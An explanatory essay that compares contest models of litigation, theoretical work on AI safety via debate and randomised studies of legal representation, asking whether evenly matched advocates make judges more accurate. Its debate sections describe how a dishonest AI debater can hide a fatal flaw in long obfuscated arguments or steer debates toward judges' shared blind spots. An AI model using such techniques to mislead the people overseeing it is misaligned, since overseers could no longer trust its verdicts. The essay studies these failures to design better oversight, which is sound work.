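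In the earlier example with six facts, nearly all the benefit of matching came from strengthening the weaker advocate. In the Hirshleifer–Osborne model, making the stronger advocate's argument four times as expensive works just as well as making the weaker advocate's argument four times as cheap, because only the ratio of costs affects the result. Weak advocates leave facts undiscovered in the six-fact example, but the model has no further facts to discover.

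The model can represent differences in skill as differences in cost, since an advocate who persuades twice as much per hour has, in effect, half the unit cost. It has no obvious place for differences in information, because the formula has no term for what either advocate knows.

The model also lets each side spend as much as it wants. In the McDonald's libel case, the company spent about 250 times what Steel and Morris had. The company could have spent more partly because it had more to lose, but Steel and Morris spent so little because they had so little money. The calculation above does not apply when a side can't afford to spend as much as it wants.

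### Close cases, favourites and underdogs

The economist Avery Katz had reached several of these conclusions by a different route. In the model of Katz (1988), in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, the judge compares two sets of arguments. The merits, M, are the number of arguments by which the plaintiff starts ahead or behind. If the plaintiff makes P arguments and the defendant makes D, the plaintiff wins when

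P + M > D + u

where u is luck, including the judge's background and biases.

An extra argument changes the verdict only if luck has left the two sides almost level. Katz assumes that small strokes of luck are more common than large ones, so an argument is most likely to change the verdict when the case is close. Both parties therefore spend most on close cases. Spending is also highest in close cases under the Hirshleifer–Osborne formula. With equal costs, α = 1 and a stake of $1 million, the parties together spend $500,000 when F = 0.5, $420,000 when F = 0.7 and $180,000 when F = 0.9.

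Katz found that spending by one side provokes spending by the other, as lawyers often say, only when the underdog is the one spending more. The underdog's extra spending makes the case closer, which gives the favourite a reason to spend more too. When the favourite spends more, the case becomes less close, and the underdog does better to cut back. In the example where each side spends $210,000 and A wins 70% of the time, if B raises its spending to $250,000, A's best reply is about $220,000. If A raises its spending to $250,000 instead, B's best reply is about $180,000.

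"Arms race" is a slightly misleading name for a contest between equals. When the merits and the advocates are both exactly even, a small increase in spending by one side gives the other almost no reason to change its own. Total spending is high because each side gains a lot from its next argument, even if the opponent never responds.

The order of moves can matter as much as how evenly the sides are matched. Katz points out that a favourite may gain by committing money in advance, for instance by keeping a lawyer on retainer. Hirshleifer and Osborne also solve their model with one side moving first. In the running example, with α = 1, if A commits about $429,000 before B decides what to spend, B's best reply is to spend nothing, and A wins for certain. If B moves first, it does best to commit only about $107,000. A then spends about $168,000 and wins 79% of the time, and both sides end up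 better off than when they choose at the same time. So even when two advocates have equal skill and equal costs, the result may still depart from the merits if one of them can commit first.

Katz also showed that a rise in one side's unit cost always lowers its chance of winning, even after the opponent adjusts. This supports the common complaint that companies and agencies that litigate often, and so more cheaply, have a systematic advantage in court over people who litigate once. However, Katz left out settlement, and most lawsuits settle. Lopsided cases may be more likely to settle, which would make the cases that reach trial closer and more expensive than disputes in general.

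### When the better presentation always wins

In the models so far, the side that presents less argument can still win. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2000), in *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems*, consider a court that always rules for the side with the better presentation. Their example is a custody dispute between two parents who both work and both get on well with the child. The parents have equally strong evidence and access to equally good lawyers, and more spending always produces a better presentation, so the parent who spends more always wins.

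Each party knows what winning is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and each side pays its own lawyers. (Baye and colleagues also compare rules that make the loser pay.) In equilibrium, a party who values winning at v million dollars spends v²/2 million. Someone who values it at $600,000 spends $180,000, and someone who values it at $1 million spends $500,000. On average, the two parties together spend about $333,000. The prize is worth an average of about $667,000 to the winner, so their spending equals half of its value, the same share as in Tullock's contest.

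If both sides know that the prize is worth exactly $1 million to each of them, they spend even more. No fixed amount is safe, because the opponent could beat it by a dollar. Each side therefore picks a random amount between zero and $1 million, and together they spend $1 million on average.

Baye and colleagues write that "justice is always served" in their model, but they mean only that the court correctly identifies the better presentation, and they deliberately take no position on any underlying truth. The prize goes to whoever wants it most, which may be desirable when two people dispute an asset but doesn't help decide whether a leaflet is true. Their result is still a reason for caution about evidence from real trials. If the bigger spender usually wins, that side may have bought a wrong decision, or the two sides may have started level and one may have prepared a better case.

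### Where the merits come from

Supporters of adversarial procedure can object that the Hirshleifer–Osborne model leaves out the purpose of having advocates. Fuller and Freedman thought that advocates change what the judge knows. In the model, F is fixed before anybody speaks, so equal amounts of argument from both sides cannot make the judge better informed. On this view, the conclusion that matched advocates spend money without improving accuracy is built into the model's assumptions.

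Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) give a partial answer in *Persuasion as a Contest* by deriving the same kind of formula from the way a judge weighs evidence. The judge starts with some belief about the case and revises it given the evidence, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Each side spends money to produce evidence, and the side in the right gets stronger evidence for the same money. The judge looks at the ratio between the two sides' evidence without knowing how much either side spent or how it produced its evidence. The merits then consist of the judge's starting belief and the advantage that truth gives in producing evidence.

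Suppose the judge starts undecided, at 50%, and the side that is right gets evidence 7/3 times as strong for each dollar. If both sides spend $1,000, the judge becomes 70% confident in the right side. The evidence has informed the judge, and F = 0.7 is a result rather than an assumption. But if both sides spend $210,000, the judge is still 70% confident, because the ratio is still 7 to 3. The first few dollars provided all the information. A more defensible version of Tullock's claim is therefore that hearing two matched advocates is better than hearing nobody, but most of what they spend adds nothing.

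The remaining errors occur because the judge in the model takes the evidence at face value, like the naive judge of Milgrom and Roberts. A judge who knew that both sides had spent the same amount would conclude with certainty that the side with stronger evidence was in the right.

Accuracy also depends on how the judge decides. The result p = 0.7 holds only if a judge who is 70% confident in A decides for A 70% of the time. Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider a judge who always chooses the side that seems more likely to be right. If both sides spent the same, this judge would never make a mistake. But then the side in the wrong would have no reason to spend that amount, and the side in the right could safely spend less. With a stake of $1 million, both sides therefore choose their spending at random. The side in the right wins about 79% of the time, and the two sides together spend about $429,000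 on average. This is nine percentage points more accurate than under the first decision rule, for almost the same total spending.

Katz's model gives another reason to doubt that F stays fixed while α rises. The model produces the same formula as Hirshleifer and Osborne's if luck follows a logistic distribution, which is a common choice, and if money and arguments are related in the right way. Both F and α then depend on how much luck matters. Suppose that at first F = 0.7 and α = 0.5, so the parties spend $210,000 on a stake of $1 million. Halving the influence of luck doubles α to 1 but also raises F to about 0.84. Spending rises to $262,000, and accuracy rises from 70% to 84%.

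So it matters why argument becomes more decisive. If more capable advocates are only better at swaying the judge, only α rises, and they spend more for the same accuracy. If they help the judge follow the case, so that fewer decisions depend on luck, accuracy rises as well. The contest model cannot predict which will happen when two AI debaters improve together.

### Results that depend on the formula

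Several of the results above hold because p depends on the ratio of the two sides' arguments. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares this with a formula in which p depends on the difference between them. With the ratio formula, one page against none wins the case, so at least one side always writes a page. That page is barely an advantage with the difference formula, and both sides may choose to write nothing.

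In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 100 to each side, and the first unit of effort raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. That unit costs 1 and adds 1 to expected winnings, so neither side has a reason to start, and each can expect to win 50. If the cost of effort halves, each side has a reason to start. The finding that cheaper argument leaves total spending unchanged therefore depends on the ratio form. Under the difference form, cheaper argument can start a contest that would not otherwise happen.

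One side may also choose not to spend anything. If the prize is worth 400 to one contestant and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and wins 93% of the time, while the second spends nothing and still has a 7% chance. If the prize were worth the same to both, the second contestant would compete too. An even match can therefore be expensive under either formula, although equal contestants do not always have to fight.

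Osório and Luppi criticise the ratio form for a different reason. It lets a side win almost every time, however bad its case, if it produces enough argument. In their alternative, part of each side's argument is weak, and the opponent can use that part to its own advantage. If a is the sound fraction of A's argument and b is the sound fraction of B's, A's chance of winning lies between 1 − b and a. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, A wins 65% of the time when the sides are matched. If B can argue at a quarter of A's cost, A's chance falls to 50%, and it stays above 40% even if B's argument costs almost nothing. Because mismatches do less damage under this formula, correcting them is worth less.

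Osório and Luppi still find that stronger arguments lead to more spending. With a stake of $1 million, the matched parties above spend $250,000 in total. If the sound fractions rise to 1 and 0.7, total spending rises to $350,000, and A still wins 65% of the time. As in the Hirshleifer–Osborne model, both advocates can improve and spend more without any gain in accuracy.

Katz's result about favourites and underdogs is less secure. Sorokin and Matros show that in the ratio form, extra effort by the leading side always makes the trailing side's next effort less effective. They note that this effect, which they call suppression, comes from the formula rather than from any fact about contests. Their own formula also allows the opposite, which they call empowerment. In research, for example, a leading firm's discoveries may leak to its rival and help it catch up. Argument could work either way.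 A debater who makes twenty claims instead of five may overwhelm the opponent, or may give the opponent fifteen more chances to find a mistake. In the second case, spending by the favourite would lead the underdog to spend more instead of deterring it.

The claim that matters most for accuracy, that equal increases in argument cancel out, also fails under some alternatives. Skaperdas and Vaidya derive a difference form by supposing that each side searches for a single piece of evidence and may not find it. In one version, an undecided judge's chance of choosing the right side is

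½ + (m/2) × (h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ is the chance that the side in the right finds its evidence, h₂ is the chance that the other side does, and m measures how strongly a piece of evidence moves the judge. Suppose m = 0.8. If both sides make a small effort and succeed 35% and 15% of the time, the judge is right 58% of the time. If both work harder and their chances double to 70% and 30%, the judge is right 66% of the time. Both sides have increased their chances in the same proportion, yet the judge is more accurate, because the side with the truth had more left to find.

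## The case that the judge and the question matter more than the match

A gain of this kind requires an honest advocate who can find what is there and a judge who can recognise it. Either condition can fail even when the advocates are evenly matched. The honest advocate may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw, or may find it and be unable to convince the judge. Computer scientists have studied these failures in mathematical models of AI debate. In these models, an even match does not guarantee that the judge reaches the truth, and sometimes the judge can reach it when the advocates are unequal.

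### Perfect debaters and a limited judge

Irving and colleagues analysed debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one expert supplies an answer for the judge to check, the judge can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku that are hard to fill in but easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can handle PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

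One of their examples is Go with a limit on the number of turns. An amateur cannot tell whether Black can force a win from a difficult position. Seeing Black's best first move would not help much, because Black also needs an answer to every reply. But if Alice says that Black wins and Bob says that White does, they can play the position out, and the amateur only has to count the score. If both play perfectly, the winner was right about the position.

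The theorem depends on how well the honest player plays, not on how evenly the two players are matched. A perfect player with a winning position beats a beginner or another perfect player. If two equally matched beginners played the same position, the winner might be the one who blundered less. Equality matters only because the designer does not know which debater will have the true answer, and so has to make both perfect.

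*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that few problems are naturally games between two players. Translating a problem into a game can make the honest player's task enormous. The 2018 result allows the honest side to simulate an exponential number of steps, which for a problem described in 100 bits could mean 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

With debaters this powerful, the judge has to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. One of their methods is cross-examination. Imagine that the answer comes from a circuit of about a million (2²⁰) simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The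 judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, which take three more. In general, a circuit of s gates requires at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

A judge who decides a question about a million-gate circuit on 23 bits has no other evidence, so Bob must be able to find the wrong gate, and the judge must be right about the gate Bob points to.

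### A flaw that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 100 steps. Every step sounds reasonable, and 99 of them are correct. Bob has good reason to believe the claim is false, perhaps because he has solved the problem another way, but neither he nor Alice can tell which step contains the error. The judge has time to check only one step, and Bob chooses it. He picks the step with the error one time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge finds nothing wrong with Alice's argument.

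In another debate, Alice's claim is true and all 100 of its steps are correct, but a dishonest Bob insists that one of them must be wrong. The judge checks a step and finds no error. To the judge, this debate looks almost exactly like the previous one. A judge who began undecided between the two situations would be only 50.25% confident in Alice's claim after finding one correct step. To become 95% confident, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100 steps.

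Alice and Bob are equal in skill, effort and information here, so they can't be matched more evenly. If Bob could narrow the flaw down to ten steps, the judge would have to check only those ten, but that would be because Bob was better at finding flaws, not because the match was more even.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range in the same way.

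They concede that this example may not be a problem in a real debate. The honest debater can explain that the proof of the test is short and easy to check, so failing to find a mistake in it is good evidence that there is none, whereas failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is no evidence that it has none. But in the physics debates, they could not find a similar difference that would expose the dishonest arguments. Some honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. In their examples of honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side.

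A debater can build an obfuscated argument with little work. They pick a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports their answer, then repeat the procedure for the subclaim. They never have to know which subclaims are false. Debate rests on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but here building the argument is easy and refuting it may be practically impossible. Better debaters help the judge only if their ability to find flaws grows faster than their ability to hide them.

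Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. This leaves out much of what experts know. A physicist may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of years of experience with similar problems, but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing out the whole argument

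*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaces the unlimited honest debater with one whose computing time is limited. Its protocols are "doubly efficient" because they limit both the honest debater's work and the judge's. The debater with the correct answer still has the higher expected payoff, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

In exchange, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In the 100-step case, Alice writes all 100 steps and Bob reads them before choosing one to challenge. He can win if he recognises a wrong step when he sees it. Requiring the whole argument in writing excludes the dishonest argument about RSA-2048, since a complete version would have to eliminate possible factors one at a time, up to about 10³⁰⁸. It also excludes honest arguments that are too long to write down.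 For example, a model that submits a large change to a program would have to document every part of the code so fully that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism.

A version of the protocol described in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) allows for human judgments that vary from one occasion to the next. One debater states a probability for each step in turn. If the opponent disputes one, the judge uses human judgments to decide who is right about it. If the opponent never objects, the first debater wins. The guarantee covers computations whose result changes only slightly when the probabilities of the human judgments change slightly.

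### Estimating where a flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the efficiency of splitting a claim into parts without requiring anybody to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim down. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover states whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
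2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a probability for the claim itself. If this differs from the estimator's earlier figure, the prover gains the size of the difference for having named the right direction and loses it for having named the wrong one.
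4. The prover chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the last level, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities, and the prover gains or loses in the same way.

The prover also earns an initial reward, which is larger on average when the estimator assigns a higher probability to the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

A simplified version of the 100-step case shows how this helps. Bob, the estimator, knows Alice's claim is false and gives it a probability of zero. He believes exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, so he gives each a 99% chance of being right. These numbers are consistent. Alice can only say that he has underestimated some step. If she picks one at random, she gains 0.01 in 99 of 100 cases and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

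If the claim is true and a dishonest Bob gives the same numbers, Alice gains 0.01 whichever step she picks. Honesty therefore does better than lying, but by so little that detecting the difference in training would take about 100 debates.

The reward is larger when the conclusion does not depend on every step, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being changed from its true answer, the conclusion of a ρ-stable argument changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has ρ = 100. In their example of a stable argument, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, so ρ = 4. To deny the claim, a dishonest estimator has to give each favourable study a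 25% chance of being wrong, and an honest prover can gain 0.25 by picking any of them.

Their theorem has two parts. For an argument with d levels, an honest prover who knows the answers to the subclaims and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful the estimator is. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

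(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that can be as small as the designer likes if the estimator does more computation. Stability is necessary only for the honest prover's guarantee. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, but it does not reward a false one.

Neither part requires the debaters to have equal computing power. The honest prover can win against a much stronger estimator, but the honest estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That term is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so a real debate would have to divide a 100-step argument over several rounds.

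The theorem shows that a good estimator of a certain size exists, but the procedure in the proof needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Ordinary training may or may not find such an estimator. The guarantee is an average over many questions and does not ensure a correct verdict on each one. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write those parts in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the current authors found and fixed.

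### Claims that need no opponent

Some claims are so easy to check that one advocate is enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly efficient protocols with a single prover for the same kind of computation with human judgments that the debate protocols handle. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also allows the person checking to make mistakes.

One of its examples is a claim about the product of two large tables of numbers. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the person can use a randomised test that needs much less arithmetic and catches a wrong product at least half the time. A wrong product passes five such tests at most one time in 32, or about 3%. The test works even if the model that supplied the product is far more capable than the person, and it doesn't need a rival model.

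The quality of the checking still matters. A person who carries out each test correctly 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of completing all five without a mistake. Extra tests protect against false claims, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Most formal work on debate, including *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), treats human judgment as an oracle, a device that returns an answer whenever the algorithm queries it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that such analyses treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. But real judges make mistakes, and the effect of a mistake depends on whether it is random or systematic.

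Random errors are fairly easy to remove. If a judge has a 10% chance of error each time they consider a question, and the errors are independent, the majority of five judgments is wrong less than 1% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a systematic error. A judge who believes that tails is "due" after ten heads will probably believe it the next time too.

A dishonest debater can build an argument around a false belief the judge holds. An equally skilled opponent may find the flawed step and point to it, but the judge will still find the step convincing and decide for the liar. This problem differs from obfuscation, where the honest debater can't locate the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement from a solution to obfuscated arguments.

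Even rare errors can matter if the debaters influence which questions reach the judge. Suppose a judge always gets the same 5% of questions wrong. A debater who can steer the debate towards any of 20 unrelated questions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that the judge will get wrong, compared with 5% for a single question chosen at random. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that a small number of wrong verdicts in training can also cause a large error in what a model learns.

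*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy that assumes people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob, who argues against it, may replace the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would survive that many errors wherever they fell. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps fails if Bob can replace the answer to just one, while the argument about the drug studies could survive several replacements.

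It is hard to decide which questions to count. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally receive but about most of the strange questions that trained debaters put to them. Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without independently known answers. Dai added that the answers relevant to one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob might be allowed to replace all of them. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes provide better answers to measure against. He said developers could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, though he did not consider this option "amazing".

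### When more judges make it worse

Carro and colleagues open their paper with the trial lawyers' maxim that a case is won or lost in jury selection. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, applied a similar idea to AI debate in a 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* Voudouris argued that matched debaters can exploit a weaker judge's systematic errors by steering arguments towards the judge's blind spots. The proposed remedy is debate-by-jury, in which several people judge the same debate. This helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but when they share a bias, combining their votes can amplify the error.

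If 11 jurors vote independently and each has a 70% chance of being right on an ordinary question, the majority is right 92% of the time. On a trick question, where a bias they all share reduces each juror's chance to 30%, the majority is right only 8% of the time, less often than a single juror.

| Share of debates that end on a trick question | One juror is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
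| 10% | 66% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 38% | 25% |

A designer who tested the jury on ordinary questions would see it do much better than one person. If the debaters then learned to end most debates on trick questions, the jury would do worse. Juries of AI models may have the same weakness, since the best small models tested in *SLMJury* (2026) made mostly the same mistakes and gained almost nothing from voting.

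Debaters can also share errors. Two copies of one model are the most evenly matched opponents possible, but if one overlooks a mistake in its own argument, the other may overlook it too. A somewhat weaker opponent with different training might catch the mistake, so a less equal pairing can be better at finding flaws.

### Making flaws findable and judges more reliable

Supporters of debate can reply that these failures are uncommon, though possible. The dishonest physics arguments worked because the debaters could not connect what they knew to the individual steps. Barnes and Christiano accept that some arguments follow the structure of a model's concepts closely enough for the model to find any flaw. If most useful arguments are like this, the honest debater can point to the mistake and obfuscation is rare. But the honest debater also has to convince the judge that a flaw in this kind of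 argument would have been easy to find. Otherwise, when a debater finds no flaw, the judge cannot tell whether the debater missed one or there was none.

Judges could also do better by learning about common tricks, taking more time or getting help from another model, an option that UK AISI includes in its research agenda. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recommends that judges treat an objection as evidence to check rather than as another unsupported claim. This would help with careless errors, but less with a false belief that the judge also relies on when checking.

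Designers can also choose the questions. They can require computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, tests for code and exact quotations for claims about documents. These requirements reduce what the judge has to take on trust, although a formal proof may prove something slightly different from the original claim. The requirements also limit what debate can be used for. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions have no argument short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. The decision to release a new AI model could easily be one of these.

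### Predictions about the judge and the question

One way to test this position is to keep the debaters evenly matched and vary how much more they know than the judge. If the judge already knows everything the debaters know, a debate should add little. As the gap in knowledge grows, the benefit should grow too, but only while the judge can still settle the narrow claim on which the debate ends. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report an improvement only for judges above a certain level of capability, which fits this prediction.

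Another prediction is that the same two copies of a model will help a judge considerably when one quotation can expose a lie, and much less when the lie is somewhere in a long chain of reasoning. The disclosure theorems give no reason to expect this difference when both advocates have access to all the evidence and can show it to the judge. The basic contest model does not predict it either, because in that model matched advocates leave the judge's accuracy at F however hard their arguments are to check.

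This position would be hard to defend if making two debaters equally skilled improved accuracy by about the same amount for strong and weak judges, and for claims that are easy and hard to check. It would also be hard to defend if the judge became steadily more accurate as two evenly matched debaters improved, even on long arguments whose conclusions depended on every step.

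## Does an even match make court decisions more accurate?

Court records show what happens when people argue with real money or years in prison at stake. Some litigants have a good lawyer and others have none, and a few courts and legal aid offices have allocated lawyers by rotation or at random. The difference a lawyer makes is fairly clear from those cases, but whether it is an improvement is much less clear, because a court rarely finds out afterwards who was right.

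### Parties who are often in court

In a 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the American legal scholar Marc Galanter divided litigants into "one-shotters", such as a couple getting divorced, and "repeat players", such as an insurance company. An insurer with thousands of claims can draft its contracts with the next dispute in mind, keep specialist lawyers and get to know the court's staff. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one, while someone with a single claim has little reason to think about precedent. Galanter expected better lawyers to help one-shotters but not to remove all of these advantages, so two parties with equally good lawyers may still be unevenly matched.

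Stanton Wheeler and colleagues later tested the idea on a century of decisions by sixteen American state supreme courts. The stronger party did only slightly better. Appeals may understate its advantage, since both sides usually have lawyers by that stage. But an experienced company may win more often because it drops its weak cases, and its win rate would then overstate how much it gains from having better lawyers.

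### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

Random assignment can separate them. From April 1993, a court clerk in Philadelphia assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a non-profit public defender office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rotation to compare the outcomes of 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

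The Defender Association put two salaried lawyers on each case, along with investigators, and had its own budget for expert witnesses. An appointed lawyer had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert, and received a flat preparation fee of $1,333 if the case ended before trial or $2,000 if it went to trial. Lawyers in comparable federal cases spent a median of 436 hours, and for that many hours the Philadelphia fee would have come to less than $5 an hour. Both groups of defendants faced the same prosecutors, so a public defender narrowed the gap between the two sides.

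Many defendants changed lawyers after the first assignment, either because of conflicts of interest or because they could now pay for their own. At the formal arraignment, only 59% of those the clerk had sent to the public defenders had one, compared with 16% of the others. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups as the clerk had first divided them, then scaled up the difference. For example, 26.2% of defendants due to get an appointed lawyer received a life sentence, compared with 19.5% of those sent to the public defenders. Dividing this 6.7-point gap by the 44-point gap in representation implies that having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 15 percentage points. This instrumental variables estimate applies to defendants whose lawyer depended on the rotation.

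After adjusting for age, criminal record, charges and other characteristics, Anderson and Heaton estimated that a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points (62%) and expected time in prison by 2.6 years (24%). The estimated drop in murder convictions, 11 percentage points (19%), is less certain. Without the adjustments, it is only 5 points and could easily be due to chance. The 11-point estimate is also no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes they tested.

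About 80% of defendants in both groups were convicted of at least one charge. The public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton think many of them avoided a murder conviction by pleading to lesser charges. Clients of appointed lawyers went to trial more often but were not acquitted much more often.

Some defendants faced charges together, with the same witnesses and police investigation. In 89 cases with two defendants, one had a public defender and the other had an appointed lawyer. Juries and judges acquitted 25 of the public defenders' clients of every charge, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients.

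Lawyers' experience matters as well as money and staffing. Anderson and Heaton cite a study by David Abrams and Albert Yoon of one public defender office in Nevada, which assigned its lawyers to cases at random. Each extra year of a lawyer's experience was associated with a sentence about 1.7% shorter. Since the lawyers all worked for the same office, the difference probably has more to do with skill than with resources.

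Anderson and Heaton also analyzed the Philadelphia data with the ordinary statistical method, which compares defendants by the lawyer they ended up with. The effect on murder convictions disappeared, and the effect on life sentences shrank from 16 points to 5. The defendants who changed lawyers after the first assignment were not a random group. Those facing weapons charges, for instance, were less likely to keep a public defender. Most earlier research on public defenders used this method, and much of it found little difference between types of lawyer.

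### Offering a lawyer at random

Philadelphia's murder trials are adversarial. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied hearings in which the judge takes a more active part. In Massachusetts, a worker or employer who disagrees with a decision about unemployment benefits can have a new hearing before an administrative judge. By then, a claims official has already collected the documents. The judge questions each witness before the two sides do.

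Between 2008 and 2010, the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a practice run by law students under professional supervision, used a random draw to decide which of 207 claimants seeking help would be offered representation. After weighting for the changing odds of the draw, 76% of claimants with an offer won, compared with 72% of those without one. The data are compatible with an offer changing the win rate by anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 16. Some statistical modelling reduces the upper end to 9.

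The offer's one clear effect was to delay the decision by about two weeks, because the student lawyers needed time to investigate and prepare. Judges later found that about a third of the Bureau's clients had been wrongly refused benefits, and for them the delay probably meant two more weeks without the money.

The trial measured the effect of being offered a lawyer, which can differ from the effect of having one. More than 90% of the claimants with an offer had a representative at the hearing, but so did roughly 39% of those without an offer, because they found help elsewhere. Greiner and Pattanayak also tried to estimate the effect of having a representative, but the result ranged from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 23, which they called "so wide as to be useless." The trial is good evidence against a large benefit from the Bureau's offers, but it does not show that representation makes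 no difference.

Several things could explain the small effect. The claimants who called the Bureau may have been unusually capable or had unusually good cases. Among those appealing a refusal who got no offer, 65% won, compared with 47% across the state. The issues may also have been simple enough for people to argue themselves. Or the judge may already have been asking the questions a lawyer would have asked. If so, a mismatch matters less when the judge investigates, but this trial cannot separate that explanation from the other two.

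Earlier researchers had compared claimants with and without representatives in hearings like these and reported that representation helped a lot. Greiner and Pattanayak distrust such comparisons. Someone who keeps looking for a lawyer after the first refusal is probably also better at finding documents and persuading witnesses to come, and lawyers may choose the clients with the strongest cases. Such selection makes lawyers look more effective than they are, whereas in Philadelphia it made public defenders look less effective. A researcher who has only the case files may not know the direction of the bias.

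Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of earlier studies of representation in civil cases and trusted only two, both randomised. Stapleton and Teitelbaum, in a 1972 book, found that offering lawyers to juveniles led to fewer findings of delinquency. Carroll Seron and colleagues found in 2001 that tenants in New York City's housing court did significantly better when they were offered a lawyer.

Two more randomised trials, both on evictions in Massachusetts, gave different results. In a District Court, almost all the tenants got some help from a legal aid lawyer with their court papers, and a random draw decided who was also offered full representation. About two thirds of those offered it kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. In a Housing Court, *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared the offer of a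 full-time legal aid lawyer with a referral to a lawyer for the day, and found no statistically significant benefit from the fuller offer.

The two courts worked very differently. *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy comparing the trials, describes lawyering in the District Court as "aggressive, confrontational, scary." In the Housing Court, tenants and landlords went straight to a court-employed housing specialist, who investigated the case and pushed them to settle, and if they didn't, the judge pushed them too. As with the unemployment hearings, a lawyer may add less when court officials do more. But the legal aid office in the District Court also sought out and screened tenants, so it may have chosen those a lawyer could help most.

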